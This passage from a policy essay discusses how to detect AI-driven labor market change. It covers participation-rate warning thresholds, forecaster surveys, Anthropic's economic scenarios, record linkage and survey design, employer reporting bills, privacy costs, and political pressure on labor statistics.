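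Testing many indicators can also produce false alarms. Six indicators for five age groups make 30 tests, and at the 5% level one or two of them would come out significant even if nothing had changed. Requiring the same result in two independent years cuts the chance of a false alarm in any one test from 1 in 20 to 1 in 400, but it delays the warning by a year.

Anthropic already runs a monitoring project for white-collar jobs, which Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026) describes as an early-warning system. The article quotes Anthropic's economists, who argue that methods chosen before any large effect appears are more reliable than explanations made afterwards. According to Fortune (2026), the system could clearly detect a rise in unemployment from 3% to 6% in the most exposed quarter of occupations.

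If those occupations employ a quarter of American workers, such a doubling means roughly 1.2 million more unemployed people. If those people stopped looking for work, the unemployment rate would hardly change. Measuring employment among people who used to work in these occupations would detect both outcomes.

### What forecasters expect

Warning levels need a baseline, which forecasts can provide. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey led by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Chicago Fed, collected predictions from five groups between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample included 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy organizations, and 38 "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions.

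Respondents forecast the participation rate twice, first given everything they expected and then on the assumption of rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The median answers were:

| | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid progress | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
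| AI specialists | 61.1% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 62.0% | 59.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 62.0% | 60.6% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

(The paper's chart has 59.1% instead of 59.3% for economists.)

Ageing alone would lower participation, so the more useful baseline is the economists' forecast of 61.5% for 2030 under slow AI progress. Their forecast under rapid progress is 2.2 points lower, a difference of about 6 million people in today's population.

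These medians are very uncertain. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' full probability distributions, the middle 80% for participation in 2030 ran from 56.9% to 65.2% overall, and from 53.1% to 64.4% under rapid progress. A rate of 59.3% would therefore fit either forecast. They also found that experts disagree more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. So we couldn't tell from better benchmark scores alone which labor market forecast is coming true.

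Participation was 61.8% in November 2026. If it moved in a straight line toward the economists' 2030 medians, it would reach about 61.0% by November 2027 under rapid progress and 61.7% under slow progress. The midpoint, about 61.4%, is roughly where a twelve-month decline becomes statistically significant.

A warning set at that level would have given a false alarm in July 2026, when participation touched 61.4% and then recovered within three months. A three-month average would have avoided this, since it bottomed out at 61.5%. Any warning level also has to be adjusted when the population estimates change. The forecasters started from 62.6% in January 2025, and the January 2026 update alone lowered measured participation by 0.4 point, a quarter of the decline economists expected by 2030.

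Even a fairly accurate alarm would often be wrong about its cause. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. Suppose the alarm would go off 70% of the time in that scenario and 10% of the time otherwise. If it does go off, the chance that rapid progress is under way is

(0.14 × 0.70) ÷ (0.14 × 0.70 + 0.86 × 0.10) = 53%

This is high enough to justify an investigation, but not an expensive policy that would be a mistake in an ordinary slump.

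### Scenarios in which everyone keeps looking

The three scenarios that Korinek and colleagues published through the Anthropic Institute in September 2026 cover more of the indicators. The scenarios differ in how capable AI becomes, how widely firms use it, how much work it automates, and how hard it is for people to change occupations. The researchers don't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

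In the model, everyone who loses a job looks for another one. The researchers acknowledge that much of the past adjustment between occupations has involved people entering and leaving the labor force, but they chose to study the case in which displaced workers become unemployed. In the extreme scenario, unemployment is 11.9% in 2030, compared with 3.8% without AI. If the additional 8.1% of the labor force stopped looking for work, they would no longer be counted in it, and the unemployment rate would be 3.8 ÷ 91.9, or 4.1%.

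| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work done by or with AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Unemployment rate, as modeled | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment rate if the additional unemployed stop looking | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| Employment-population ratio in either case | 59.5% | 59.4% | 59.0% | 54.4% |
| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

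(The employment-population ratios assume that participation would otherwise stay at 61.8%.)

The United States had the same unemployment rate, 4.1%, in October 2026. In the most disruptive scenario in the set, the share of adults at work could therefore fall by five points while the headline unemployment rate was at a level nobody would find alarming.

The substantial scenario is harder to detect. It lowers the employment-population ratio by only half a percentage point over more than three years, which ageing or a population update could easily hide. Factor incomes would give a clearer signal than jobs, because the labor share falls from 60% to 56.1%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' series starts from a lower level, 53.0% in late 2026, so an equal proportional fall would take it to about 49.6%.

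Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could reveal which scenario is unfolding. That may be optimistic, since the model's three scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. Data showing little change in 2027 would be compatible with all of them. AI's share of the work should move before employment does, which is another reason to measure it properly.

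Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lists objections from economists who reviewed the model. Some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. Others saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, or thought the modest one understated what the data already show. The economists also pointed out that the model doesn't follow individual workers, so it can only roughly describe what happens to people who lose their jobs.

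A reasonable warning rule would have two stages:

1. Investigate if the three-month average of participation falls to 61.4% or below by November 2027, after correction for population updates, or if the labor share falls by more than a point in a year. (A smaller fall could disappear in a revision.)
2. Issue a warning if people of the same age remain less likely to work a year later, few of them are searching, fewer people are starting jobs from outside the labor force, and AI's share has risen in the activities that lost workers.

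The exact thresholds are open to argument. A government that would rather risk a false alarm than miss a real change should choose less demanding ones.

### Building the account from records

The Nordic countries are closest to having such an account. Their residents have identity numbers that link records on tax, education, benefits, migration and death, so statisticians can follow nearly everyone without interviewing them. Karger and colleagues cite a study of AI by Humlum and Vestergaard that used such records from Denmark. It found a fall in early-career employment like the one in American payroll data, but the fall wasn't strongly linked to whether employers had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it.

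Registers also don't show that someone is looking for work unless the person claims a benefit or registers as a job seeker, and they rarely record unpaid care for a parent. Interviews with a random sample of the people on the list could measure both.

The United States collects the necessary data, but in separate systems. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the Census Bureau's LEHD program, which links workers to employers through Social Security numbers. Researchers can follow people through a period without work and into their next job, with a delay of four to six months. The records cover only employees and include industries but not occupations. Someone who disappears from the records may be unemployed, self-employed, retired or abroad, so wage records alone would put far too many people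 in the "not observed" row. Adding records of pensions, disability benefits, college enrollment and deaths would account for many of them.

Brookings' *States are innovating on labor market data. The feds could, too* points to the states as a source of better records. Employers already report each worker's pay to state unemployment insurance agencies every quarter, and some states have begun to ask for job titles and hours. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) recommends that every state collect these details. The think tank prefers this to adding questions to the federal survey of job openings and turnover, which only 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete each month.

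To get data sooner, the Economic Innovation Group (2026) proposes combining these job statistics with the National Directory of New Hires, a federal database of people who have just started a job. It also wants AI companies to report usage in a standard form. A related problem, according to Brookings' *How tech firms should address job concerns and skill development* (2026), is that private companies collect data on the digital economy that officials and researchers can't see.

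### Asking the people who have no job

The National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which interviews the same people for decades, will begin following a new generation in 2027. The Foundation for American Innovation has drafted questions about AI for that survey and for the CPS.

In the draft youth survey, workers and students would say how they expect AI to affect their job prospects, but young people who neither work nor study would only answer questions about using AI tools. Most of the proposed yearly CPS questions would also go only to people with jobs. The surveys would therefore collect a lot of data on how workers use AI but little on people whom nobody hired.

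Two more questions would help. Interviewers could ask everyone without a job what kind of work they would look for, which would distinguish people who want programming jobs from people who want to wait tables. They could also ask those who aren't looking whether they had given up on an occupation, and why. People may wrongly blame AI for a rejection, so their answers wouldn't prove the cause, but they would show which jobs people had stopped trying to get.

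### Making companies report

Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced a bill in November 2025, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, that would collect data from employers. Major companies and federal agencies would have to report AI-related job effects to the Labor Department every quarter, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2025). MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that this would include positions left unfilled because of AI, as well as layoffs, hiring and retraining.

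Unfilled positions are worth including because missing entry begins there. But a company can only report a position it once had or planned. If a new insurer employs 50 people where an older one would have needed 500, it has no unfilled positions to report.

The reports would also depend on why managers think they made a decision. Brookings warns that executives have an incentive to credit AI for cuts, because a CEO looks better adopting AI than admitting to having hired too many people. A legal duty to report could reverse this incentive if the reports led to bad publicity or a tax on automation, and companies might then blame weak sales for the same cuts. In either case, the number of "AI layoffs" would partly reflect which explanation suited the companies.

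Goldschlag notes that the longer a firm has used AI, the less it can separate AI's effects from those of its other investments, so survey questions about those effects also become harder to answer. In the Census Bureau surveys he summarizes, more than 95% of firms said that AI hadn't affected their number of employees, and the rest were about evenly split between increases and decreases. Counting hires and workers by occupation doesn't require firms to identify the cause of a change, but researchers then have to look for it themselves.

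### Privacy and cost

A government could use a record of everyone's work, illness, imprisonment and migration to find immigrants or deny benefits, and a thief could use it for blackmail. Statistical offices reduce these risks by replacing names with codes, restricting access and publishing only totals. The Foundation for American Innovation has proposed a secure hub at the Labor Department, where independent experts would analyze combined data on AI use, jobs and wages.

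Safeguards reduce the detail that statistics can show. To protect businesses' confidentiality, the Census Bureau withholds about 28% of the state-level figures from its biweekly survey on AI use, by Goldschlag's count. Similar rules for the account would first remove small towns and small occupations, where a local collapse like that of the British coalfields might begin. The account could also miss people who are working. If immigrants believe that the tax office shares its records with the immigration authorities, some will take unreported jobs out of fear.

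Linking existing records costs much less per person than interviewing. The CPS group has 1,500 people, but detecting a one-point change would take more than 21,000, and the survey can't expand fourteenfold for every group of interest. Improving wage records would shift part of the cost to employers, who would have to convert their job titles into official occupation codes. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests federal standards, and possibly language models, to make that easier.

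### Pressure and targets

A government has reason to dislike an indicator showing that it needs fewer of its citizens. In August 2025, President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, after a weak jobs report, and claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged. An agency under such pressure can change a definition, delay a release or stop funding an inconvenient survey, all without inventing numbers. Fixed publication dates help, as does giving outside researchers secure access to the underlying records so they can recalculate the results.

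The account is fairly resistant to relabeling. The British miners who ended up on sickness benefits would have been counted in a different row, but the number at work would still have fallen.

Governments could still improve the figures without making people's work matter more. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once governments use them for control. If ministers promised to keep 60% of adults above an earnings floor of $26,000, the cheapest way would be to subsidize people earning $25,000 and ignore those earning nothing. If they promised to get more people into work, they could pay a million people to do jobs nobody needs done, which would raise employment, hours and earnings.

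If these were public jobs, they wouldn't raise the Bureau's labor share, which excludes government. But a subsidy for private employers could add pointless jobs in the private sector too. To find out whether the work matters, auditors would have to check what happens when it stops, for example by comparing output at offices that lose subsidized staff with output at similar offices that keep them.
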